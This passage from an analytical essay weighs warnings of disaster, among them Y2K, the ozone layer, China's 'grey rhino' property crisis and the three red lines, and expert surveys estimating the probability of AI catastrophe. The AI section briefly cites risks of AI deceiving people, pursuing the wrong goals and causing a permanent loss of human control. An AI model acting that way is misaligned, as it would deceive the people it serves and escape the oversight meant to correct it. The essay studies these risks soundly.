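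The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated 300 billion dollars or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Bayesian Investor lists Y2K among failed warnings. Meadows recalls that when it was still easy to act, people called the first programmer to make a fuss about the problem "Chicken Little".

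Sceptics of the spending on Y2K repairs point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders reply that those countries used software that American firms had already repaired, and that some of them depended less on computers. The fault was real, since unrepaired programs did produce wrong dates. The dispute is over how much of the spending was necessary and how many faults people could have fixed cheaply after they appeared. Settling it would require comparing repaired and unrepaired copies of similar systems, and national totals are a poor substitute.

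Governments heeded the warning about the ozone layer, though slowly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Later agreements phased the gases out almost entirely, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

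If the Y2K repairs did prevent a disaster, the Y2K warning is a real case of what Taleb imagined with his cockpit doors, a warning that looks false because people heeded it. The ozone warning largely avoided this problem because some of the damage came before the remedy. Scientists had measured the ozone loss and traced it to chlorine, and they then saw chlorine levels fall after production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell. If a threat would do all its harm at once, with no visible damage beforehand, there is no such evidence, so the people who prevent it will have the hardest time proving that they prevented anything.

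Even a prediction that clearly failed can be hard to classify. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation within about a decade. NeuroLogica Blog's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) attributes the failure largely to the green revolution, a dramatic rise in farm yields. Plant breeders brought about that rise, and they had started work well before the book appeared. Ehrlich's prediction was wrong, but it might have come true without their new crops.

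### The Cassandra coefficient

Clarke and his co-author R.P. Eddy, another former White House security official, tried to find a way to identify modern Cassandras before a disaster. In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra the power to foresee disasters and cursed her so that nobody would believe her. Clarke and Eddy studied seven events: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. In each, they thought, an expert had given an accurate warning that those in charge ignored. They turned the features these cases shared into a score, the "Cassandra coefficient".

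According to The Washington Times (2017), the score has four components with 24 factors between them, and users rate each component high, medium, low or absent:

- The warning itself. One factor is "initial occurrence syndrome", the reluctance to believe in something that has never happened before.
- The decision makers. They may, for example, reject a warning because the remedy offends their ideology, or each assume that somebody else is responsible.
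- The person giving the warning, who should be a proven expert and rely on data.
- The critics, who may be protecting a professional or financial interest.

The coefficient mixes up whether a warning is right with whether it will be ignored. Clarke wrote in The Pennsylvania Gazette that these features should distinguish someone likely to be right from a baseless scaremonger. But Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) says the coefficient assesses the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning, and many of the factors fit that description better. An "off-putting personality" helps explain why nobody listened to an expert, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right, and many cranks have one too. In their introduction, Clarke and Eddy say the score covers both questions, so a high total could mean that a warning is sound, or only that it is unpopular.

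The factors that bear on accuracy are sensible but weak. Clarke told an audience at MIT that a true Cassandra is a recognised expert who has studied the data and challenges other experts to prove her wrong, which they can't (MIT News reported the talk in *Why we should welcome warnings*). This test would rule out many cranks, but it helps less when two recognised experts disagree, or when the claim concerns an event decades away that nobody could disprove today. One of Clarke's Cassandras is the climate scientist James Hansen, whose 1988 testimony to Congress proved right. Hansen now warns that the sea could rise by 5 to 9 metres in as little as 50 years. Even a 5-metre rise in that time would average 10 centimetres a year, about twenty times the present rate. He could still be right, because ice sheets may collapse suddenly, but his success in 1988 isn't enough to show that he is.

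Clarke and Eddy built the coefficient only from warnings that came true, so it can't show how often false alarms have the same features. They know that most predictions of doom are wrong, and their book briefly discusses Y2K and *The Population Bomb*, but Bayesian Investor found it unclear how their advice would help anyone avoid such mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested the coefficient on a mix of true and false warnings.

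Informal trials are not encouraging. Bayesian Investor applied the 24 factors to the Madoff case, one of the seven cases Clarke and Eddy had derived them from. He judged that ten supported the warning, eight didn't and six were unclear, and concluded that the method would have given warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority. This was one reader's judgement, but he knew that Madoff was guilty, which should have raised his score. Another of the Cassandras, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, had been right about Citigroup before the 2008 crisis. In December 2010 she predicted fifty to a hundred sizeable defaults by American local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nothing close to that followed. She was presumably just as expert and attentive to data the second time.

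A fair test would start with a list of warnings from some past year, including forgotten ones. People who didn't know the outcomes would score them using documents written at the time, with names and dates removed where possible. If high scores were twice as common among true warnings as among false ones, a high score in the earlier example would raise the chance that an alarm was true from 19 to 32 per cent. About two out of three high-scoring alarms would still be false, but the higher chance would justify more expensive precautions.

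Clarke and Eddy's suggested responses suit this uncertainty better than their score does. NDU Press (2017) lists them as surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention. A government can watch a doubtful threat cheaply and pay for prevention only if the signs get worse. Clarke and Eddy also propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no department covers. Bayesian Investor thought the office cheap enough to be worth trying but saw little reason to expect much from it.

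Artificial intelligence was one of the book's open cases. The possible Cassandra was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that a machine far cleverer than people would probably wipe them out unless its makers built human values into it from the start. In a commentary for the news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether he was a modern Cassandra and didn't answer. They also endorse no current warning in the book's introduction, although Clarke wrote in The Pennsylvania Gazette that the world was ignoring experts "who are very likely to be right". The book also wrongly says that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. According to Bayesian Investor, fewer than half did, and many expected only that machines would reach human level.

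Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to do anything. If he is right, a government that waits for the danger to become obvious will act too late. But by the same argument, no number of quiet years would count against the warning, even if it were a false alarm.

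## What China did after officials named their grey rhinos

Senior Chinese officials called property a grey rhino, using Wucker's term, and regulators then limited what developers could borrow. In Clarke and Eddy's seven cases, by contrast, the people in charge ignored an expert's warning. If naming a grey rhino helps, it should have helped in China, yet the country's property slump has now lasted more than five years.

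### The commentary of July 2017

On 17 July 2017 the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, ran a front-page commentary urging officials to guard against both black swans and grey rhinos. An English digest, China Daily's *Keeping financial risks at bay* (2017), includes calls for tighter control of credit and for contingency plans against dangers such as real estate bubbles and shadow banking (lending outside the regulated banking system). On the day of the commentary, an index of small companies in Shenzhen fell 4.3 per cent, according to CNNMoney (2017). ChiNext, a market for high-tech companies, fell 5.1 per cent to its lowest close since early 2015.

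Wucker told Jaye that the fall showed how powerfully her concept had conveyed that the government was serious. But investors had other news to react to. Over the weekend, Caixin Global's *China to Set Up Cabinet-Level Committee for Financial Oversight* (2017) had reported President Xi Jinping's plan for a new body to coordinate financial regulation, and Monday the 17th was the first trading day since. The consultancy Capital Economics concluded from accounts of the leaders' speeches that the recent credit tightening would continue indefinitely. That was bad news for anyone who had bought small stocks with borrowed money, whether or not the newspaper had mentioned grey rhinos.

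The commentary also publicised a tightening campaign that was already working. The rating agency Moody's estimated that shadow banking barely grew in the first half of 2017 and shrank relative to the economy for the first time since 2012, according to an article on the website of ICBC, a large Chinese bank.

Ten days later Yang Weimin, a senior economic official, named the dangers he had in mind. Xinhua's *No change in China's deleveraging course* (2017) lists five: the debts of state-owned companies, shadow banking, the real estate bubble, local government debt and illegal fundraising. Yang wanted the authorities to tackle them in order of seriousness and urgency. Property was not the top priority. BOFIT (2017), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that Xi had concentrated his criticism on shadow lending and state-owned firms.

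### Why the term caught on

Xi gave the term far more weight in January 2019, when he told provincial and ministerial leaders to be on high alert for black swans and to prevent grey rhinos. According to Xinhua's official summary, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, his speech covered risks in politics, ideology, technology and the party itself as well as the economy. In October 2022 he told the party congress that both kinds of event might occur at any time, according to the State Council's website. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, has counted Taiwanese independence as a grey rhino, according to *China's 20th Party Congress Report* by the American think tank CSIS. Beijing may well consider that a grave threat, but it has not neglected it, so officials who use the term this widely mean little more than "serious danger".

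An interviewer at the Carnegie Council asked Wucker why the grey rhino idea had struck such a chord in China, Taiwan and Korea while Americans resisted it. She had asked her Chinese publisher and the people who organised her speeches a similar question. They kept telling her that China had very big problems that it wasn't dealing with, and she replied that the United States did too. The explanation she liked best came from a friend, who said she was making it "culturally okay" to talk about frightening things that people had no tool for discussing. Some Americans told her that only an idiot would fail to deal with something obvious. She thought Americans resisted the idea partly because they believed their country was exceptional.

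A friend's remark and some conversations with people who were promoting her book are thin evidence about two societies. She also gave the interview after the People's Daily commentary, so a simpler explanation is that many Chinese people took up the phrase because the party had. Yangtze IDEI's *Will the Gray Rhino Harm China's Young Market Economy?* (2017), from a research institute at Nanjing University, describes the term as "suddenly" becoming a buzzword after the commentary. A press article reposted as MCLC's *2019 a sensitive year for China* reports that officials echoed Xi's 2019 speech at hundreds of local party meetings. CSIS's *How the CCP Governs* reproduces a town's party document that repeats his sentence about swans and rhinos almost word for word. This repetition doesn't show that officials found the words liberating.

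The party's endorsement can't explain everything, though. The Chinese edition came out in February 2017, according to South China Morning Post's *Beware the ‘grey rhinos’ of economic risk or ‘prepare for pain’*, and a Xinhua reporter was already using the term that March, four months before the commentary (Du, 2017). Monthly sales of the book before and after 17 July would help to separate the two explanations, as would sales in Taiwan and South Korea, where the People's Daily has no authority. Wucker gives neither. Her friend may also be right for a political reason more than a cultural one, because where it is risky to criticise policy, a phrase that the party newspaper has printed is a safe way to raise the subject.

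### Property and the three red lines

In August 2020, Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, called property a grey rhino and the biggest threat to the country's financial stability, according to Yicai Global's *Property Developers' Debt*. In November he called it the greatest grey rhino in finance. Reuters quoted him as saying that property-related loans made up 39 per cent of all bank loans, not counting a large amount of bonds, shares and trust investments.

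Between these two statements, on 20 August, the housing ministry and the central bank met the largest developers and proposed limits on their debt, known as the "three red lines". A developer had to satisfy three conditions:

- its liabilities, leaving out money that buyers had paid in advance, were at most 70 per cent of its assets;
- its net debt was no greater than its equity;
- its cash at least covered its short-term debt.

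Under China's "three red lines" policy, a developer that met all three limits could increase its debt by up to 15 per cent a year, and one that failed all three could not increase it at all. Chen, Du and Ma (2024), in *Spillover Effects of RE Sector*, call the policy unexpected and the first to constrain developers' liabilities. The policy began with a pilot group of twelve developers and applied to all developers from January 2021, according to Manso (2026), in *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis*.

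The 70 per cent limit was harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that, excluding buyers' advance payments, a developer has assets of 75 and liabilities of 60, a ratio of 80 per cent. To reach 70 per cent by selling assets and repaying debt, it must sell 25, a third of its assets. At a 10 per cent discount, it must sell half. At a 20 per cent discount, selling everything would only just repay its debts, leaving its owners nothing. Many developers needed to sell at once, which made discounts likely.

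Evergrande, China's second-biggest developer, had borrowings of about 124 billion dollars in November 2020, according to Asia Financial. In June 2021 it missed a payment of 513.7 million yuan, and creditors froze some of its assets. Beijing declined to rescue it. That October, The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Leadership Sets Out to Hunt the Gray Rhino* interpreted this as a determination to deal with the danger at last. *Evergrande and Beyond* (Wang and Yan, 2025) dates the official start of the company's collapse to 3 December 2021, when it announced that it could not meet its debts.

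Yang had named property as a grey rhino three years before the red lines. On the same day he named shadow banking, which regulators were already curbing, so naming a danger can't explain why they acted on one and left the other. A likelier reason is that curbing property would have hurt the economy and local governments' budgets, because officials who pressed developers to borrow less would have reduced their own income from land sales. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that property accounts for 26 per cent of China's economy, and they put local governments' income from land sales in 2022 at 6.7 trillion yuan, equal to 61 per cent of their revenues.

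The delay wasn't necessarily neglect. In *Beware of the gray rhino* (2020), Chiu, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, objects to Wucker's book that people may handle one problem badly because they are concentrating on a worse one. China's regulators could make this argument about 2017, when they were reining in shadow banks after years of fast growth and the state sector was deep in debt. The argument is less convincing for 2020. That November, *China real estate developers* (2020), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reported that the campaign had somewhat controlled the debts of state-owned firms but not those of private ones, of which developers were the largest part.

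### The slump since 2021

The housing slump has outlasted the red lines. Beijing had suspended them by 2023 to protect economic growth, Huang reports in *Why China's housing policies have failed*, a paper published that year for the Peterson Institute in Washington. By early 2026 regulators had stopped asking some developers for monthly figures, and the government had turned to absorbing unsold homes, according to China Policy's *red lines fade as 2026 real estate policy pivots to destocking*.

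In October 2026 new-home prices were 2.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's new home prices fall again in October* (2026). This was the smallest annual fall in almost a year, but the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Çin'de konut fiyatları düşmeyi sürdürdü* (2026) reports that prices have been falling year on year since April 2022. Property investment in the first ten months of 2026 fell 21.6 per cent from the same months of 2025, and the floor area of new property sold fell 13.7 per cent. Developers are starting less than a quarter as much building as at the 2021 peak, according to SteelOrbis' *China's real estate investments fall further in Jan-Oct 2026* (2026).

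Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026) is more hopeful, reporting that the stock of unsold new homes had shrunk for eight months in a row. But the stock also shrinks when developers build less, so this isn't much evidence that buyers are coming back. Average new-home prices can also mislead. In a private index of 100 cities, they rose 2.02 per cent over the year because developers were launching expensive projects, while resale prices fell 6.72 per cent (SteelOrbis' *New house prices in 100 Chinese cities up 2.02 percent* (2026)).

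The trouble has also spread beyond private developers. Zhuhai Huafa, a conglomerate owned by a local government, has missed payments on investment products, according to The Business Times' *China home price slump drags on despite latest stimulus push*. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts quoted in the article expect new-home sales to keep falling through 2029.

### Too late, harmful or protective?

Some people think the red lines came too late, others that they set off the crisis, and others that they prevented a worse one. These views conflict less than they seem to, because each compares what happened with a different alternative. The first group compares it with the same limits in 2017, the second with gentler limits in 2020, or none, and the third with debt growing until something else stopped it.

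The limits may have come too late, because a limit is easier to meet when debts are smaller. If the developer in the example had faced it when its liabilities were 73 per cent of its assets, it would have needed to sell only a tenth of those assets. This supports the "too late" reading only if developers were closer to the limits in 2017, which researchers could check by applying the three tests to the companies' accounts for that year.

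Several studies blame the limits for setting off the crisis. Huang writes that the limits led developers to default on a record number of debts and triggered the worst housing slump since 1998. Manso also describes forced restructuring leading to defaults and then to weaker demand for homes. Li's 2025 University of Hong Kong thesis, *An analysis of China's "three red lines" property rules' impact*, uses data on individual projects and plots of land to study how the policy led to cash shortages and local price crashes. The timing fits, since Evergrande missed its payment ten months after the announcement. The policy was also abrupt, much like a decision in Wucker's panic stage, although no disaster had yet struck.

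Even if the red lines triggered the slump, developers' debt was part of the cause. A developer whose liabilities equal 80 per cent of its assets is ruined when those assets lose 20 per cent of their value, whether the fall comes from a government limit, a pandemic or a shortage of buyers. The slump continued after the red lines were suspended, but they could still have started it, because buyers who have watched developers leave flats unfinished have good reason to stay away even after lenders relax.

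The best evidence that the limits were protective comes from individual companies. A study described by CUHK Business School found that developers with more debt were more likely to suffer a share price crash, and that the red lines lowered this risk. Liu Shui, an analyst at a Chinese property research firm, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Edge Singapore, that the policy had "reached its target" because many aggressive developers had defaulted. Defaults are an odd measure of success for a policy meant to prevent a financial crisis, but they may have spared the banks something worse. With 39 per cent of bank lending tied to property, a loss of a tenth on those loans would have cost the banks about 4 per cent of their total lending. The economy has also kept growing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it reached the lower end of the government's target of 4.5 to 5 per cent. However,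 The Straits Times' *China’s economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) attributes almost 40 per cent of that growth to net exports, which are weak evidence of whether the red lines worked.

Researchers could test whether the limits caused the damage by comparing developers that were just inside a red line in mid-2020 with those just outside it. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy was unexpected, so few developers could have adjusted their accounts beforehand. If those just outside the line defaulted much more often, the limits were probably the cause. If defaults rose with debt but did not jump at the line, the developers' own fragility would be the better explanation. The comparison would probably understate the harm, since one developer's default frightens lenders to the others.

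Comparing cities would solve part of that problem. If prices fell mainly where the restricted developers had most of their projects, the limits were probably responsible. If prices fell just as far in cities with few such developers and many empty homes, builders had built more homes than people wanted, and prices would have dropped eventually under any policy. That result would strengthen the case that the limits made the crash happen earlier and kept it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

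It is hard to know how bad a crash would have been without the red lines, and the Y2K repairs pose the same problem. The nearest comparison is with countries that let a property boom run until it collapsed, such as the United States before 2008. But China's largest banks, unlike America's, belong to the state, which could have kept them open even without the red lines.

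## Whether an AI catastrophe is probable and visible enough to qualify

When Guo Shuqing called property a grey rhino, he could point to the 39 per cent of bank loans tied to it. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe. The evidence is mostly expert opinion, so whether an AI catastrophe qualifies as a grey rhino depends on how far to trust the experts and on which catastrophe they mean.

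### Wucker and Upwork on AI and jobs

When Wucker called AI an unidentified rhino in 2017, she was thinking of jobs, not extinction. She told Jaye that some people thought robots would never do very much, while others thought they would take jobs but create many more. She expected the nature of the disruption to stay unclear for some time.

Monahan (2024), in *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, was more confident. She runs the research institute of Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. After consulting more than 20 experts, she concluded that AI is one of several grey rhinos, along with remote work, young employees' expectations and wages that buy less. In her institute's survey, 52 per cent of business leaders expected generative AI to disrupt their workforce, 36 per cent didn't, and 12 per cent were unsure.

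Several of Monahan's rhinos are trends an employer might welcome, and Upwork gains if firms believe workers will want several jobs at once. She also argues that AI's arrival was fairly predictable because the technology dates from the 1950s, but knowing that people had been trying to build it for seventy years did not make it possible to predict when they would succeed. Large job losses may still turn out to be a grey rhino, but they are not what most alarmed the people who issued warnings in 2023.

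### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the companies couldn't agree on one quickly. They argued that the companies were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and they listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". They wanted the companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

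More than 1,100 people signed the letter within a week, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000. But no executives of the leading AI companies supported the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), which also noted reports that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

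Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he worried about misuse, and that it was hard to see how anyone could stop "bad actors from using it for bad things".

On 30 May 2023, Hinton joined Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the people who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence among the signers, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

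The May signers warned of a worse outcome than the March signers but, unlike them, didn't call for a pause. Neither group gave a probability. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without thinking either likely in a given year, so someone could sign the May statement and still consider extinction improbable. The statement is a claim about priorities and doesn't establish that AI is a grey rhino.

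Critics quickly called the May statement marketing. In March the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had already written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An essay in Undark made the same point, that a technology able to end human existence must also be powerful and therefore important. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a bid for influence, because social media companies had also asked for regulation and then helped write it. According to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas pointed out that a pause might have frozen OpenAI's lead. She contrasted this with the signers' lobbying for "risk mitigation" while OpenAI funded its own ideas about how to govern AI.

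This explains Altman's signature better than Hinton's, since Hinton had just given up his job at an AI company. It also does little to explain why many researchers said much the same thing privately in a survey. But the critics were right to discount the number of signatures. People who sign the same sentence after reading the same arguments aren't hundreds of independent witnesses, just as a second expert who merely repeats the first adds no evidence.

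Other critics thought the statement distracted people from harms already under way. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, wrote on Twitter that the "real, existing risks" were global warming and nuclear weapons. The Undark essay predicted that action against extinction would amount to white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, far less than the effort needed to reverse AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. This argument is about where to spend money and attention, so extinction could still be likely even if it is right.

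### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. About 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and each answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What they estimated | Researchers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
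|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Still, 68 per cent thought the long-run effects of machines that could outdo people at every task were more likely to be good than bad.

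The second row of the table is odd because respondents rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap appeared in 2022. Respondents probably gave the higher rating because naming a particular cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

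AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 answers. On the first question in the table, the mean rose to 18.3 per cent and the median doubled to 10 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

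The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but opinion shifted less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a small share of them move up a step, and the mean rose by only two points. Non-response matters more, since only about a tenth of those invited replied. If the others were half as likely as respondents to put the chance at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. This makes the survey a useful check on the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing, since most respondents had no powerful product to advertise.

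Researchers can think extinction possible without worrying much about it. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent said the spread of false information with AI's help deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

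### Forecasters and experts far apart

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with "superforecasters", people who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its first large tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimate for this happening by 2100 was about 2 per cent, and the AI experts' was 12 per cent. For 2030 the medians were 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

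In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. A government that wanted a single figure could take the plain average, which is 10 per cent. It could also use a common method for combining forecasts, converting both figures to odds and taking their geometric mean, which gives 1.7 per cent. The first result is about six times the second, and the data don't show which method is right.

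Neither group's forecasts are clearly more credible. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which is weak evidence of how well they can forecast eighty years ahead. The experts know the technology better, but people who think AI may end the world are more likely to make a career of studying that risk.

### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

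In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about a lower threshold and a nearer date. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

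The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new precautions specific to AI, and one in which they take practical and cost-effective precautions. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
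| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for the experts' average answer on dangerous capabilities. The individual answers varied more widely. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 points, depending on how many experts rated this one. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

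The panel was not a random sample. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and every expert rated only the risks in their own field, which they may have been inclined to take seriously. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20 per cent of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may overestimate extreme outcomes, and say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten.

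### Can such estimates guide policy?

There is a good case that these numbers are too weak to base policy on. Bridge inspectors can look up what happened to other corroded girders, but there is no record of a civilisation building machines cleverer than itself, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026).

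*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that small changes of wording moved their answers a long way. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The paper also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

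Experts also disagree widely about how probable a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. It found that many machine learning experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and comparing the two halves' estimates some months later.

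But a government that dismisses the estimates and does nothing is also guessing, because it is acting as if the chance were close to zero. How much the uncertainty matters depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose the loss would be 1,000,000 and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent the precaution is worth up to 120, and at the concerned group's 20 per cent it is worth up to 20,000. Both groups should agree to pay 100 for it, but they would disagree about paying 5,000 unless one side changed its mind. The estimates are therefore good enough to justify cheap measures, such as independent testing, but not to decide whether to stop development for years.

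### Extinction or permanent loss of control

Most estimates put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control well below 50 per cent, though a few individuals go higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several statements from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

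These people chose to speak, so we can't infer their colleagues' views from theirs. Irving's estimate also appears in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its speakers aren't representative and that safety teams are overrepresented. One speaker, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, called his own figure of at least 10 per cent absurdly high, according to the Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* in SMARTmania. Another, Mary Phuong, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

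Williams's condition is the right one because a grey rhino's probability should be the chance of disaster if nobody does more than now. AI Impacts set no such condition, so some of its respondents may have assumed that governments would step in, and their figures may be too low for this purpose. But a respondent who gave the median answer of 10 per cent would put the chance at 50 per cent without further precautions only if they expected those precautions to remove four-fifths of the danger. Some respondents may have expected that, but AI Impacts didn't ask.

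The danger is visible in the sense that nearly everyone has heard of it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that a September 2026 poll also found a majority who saw such a risk. The danger's approach is harder to see. In Clarke and Eddy's terms, the experts have given strategic warning without tactical warning, since none can say when, how or through which system control would be lost. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which is about as specific as the warnings get.

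People who work inside the AI companies are best placed to see more of the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they resemble the Argentine bankers who backed a write-off only over the telephone. His account of private conversations is hard to check, though the heads of both companies had publicly signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

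On this evidence, extinction is not a grey rhino, because most people who have estimated its probability don't think it is likely. It is closer to a grey swan, although a 10 per cent probability is very high for one. It can still be well worth preventing, even if it is improbable.

### A catastrophe at the Delphi threshold

The catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues defined has a better claim to being a grey rhino, and their business-as-usual scenario already fits the test. No single risk reaches an even chance, and the highest is 21.5 per cent. But the label depends on the chance that at least one risk causes a catastrophe, which the panel didn't estimate. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 85 per cent. If they always occurred together, it would be no more than about 21.5 per cent.

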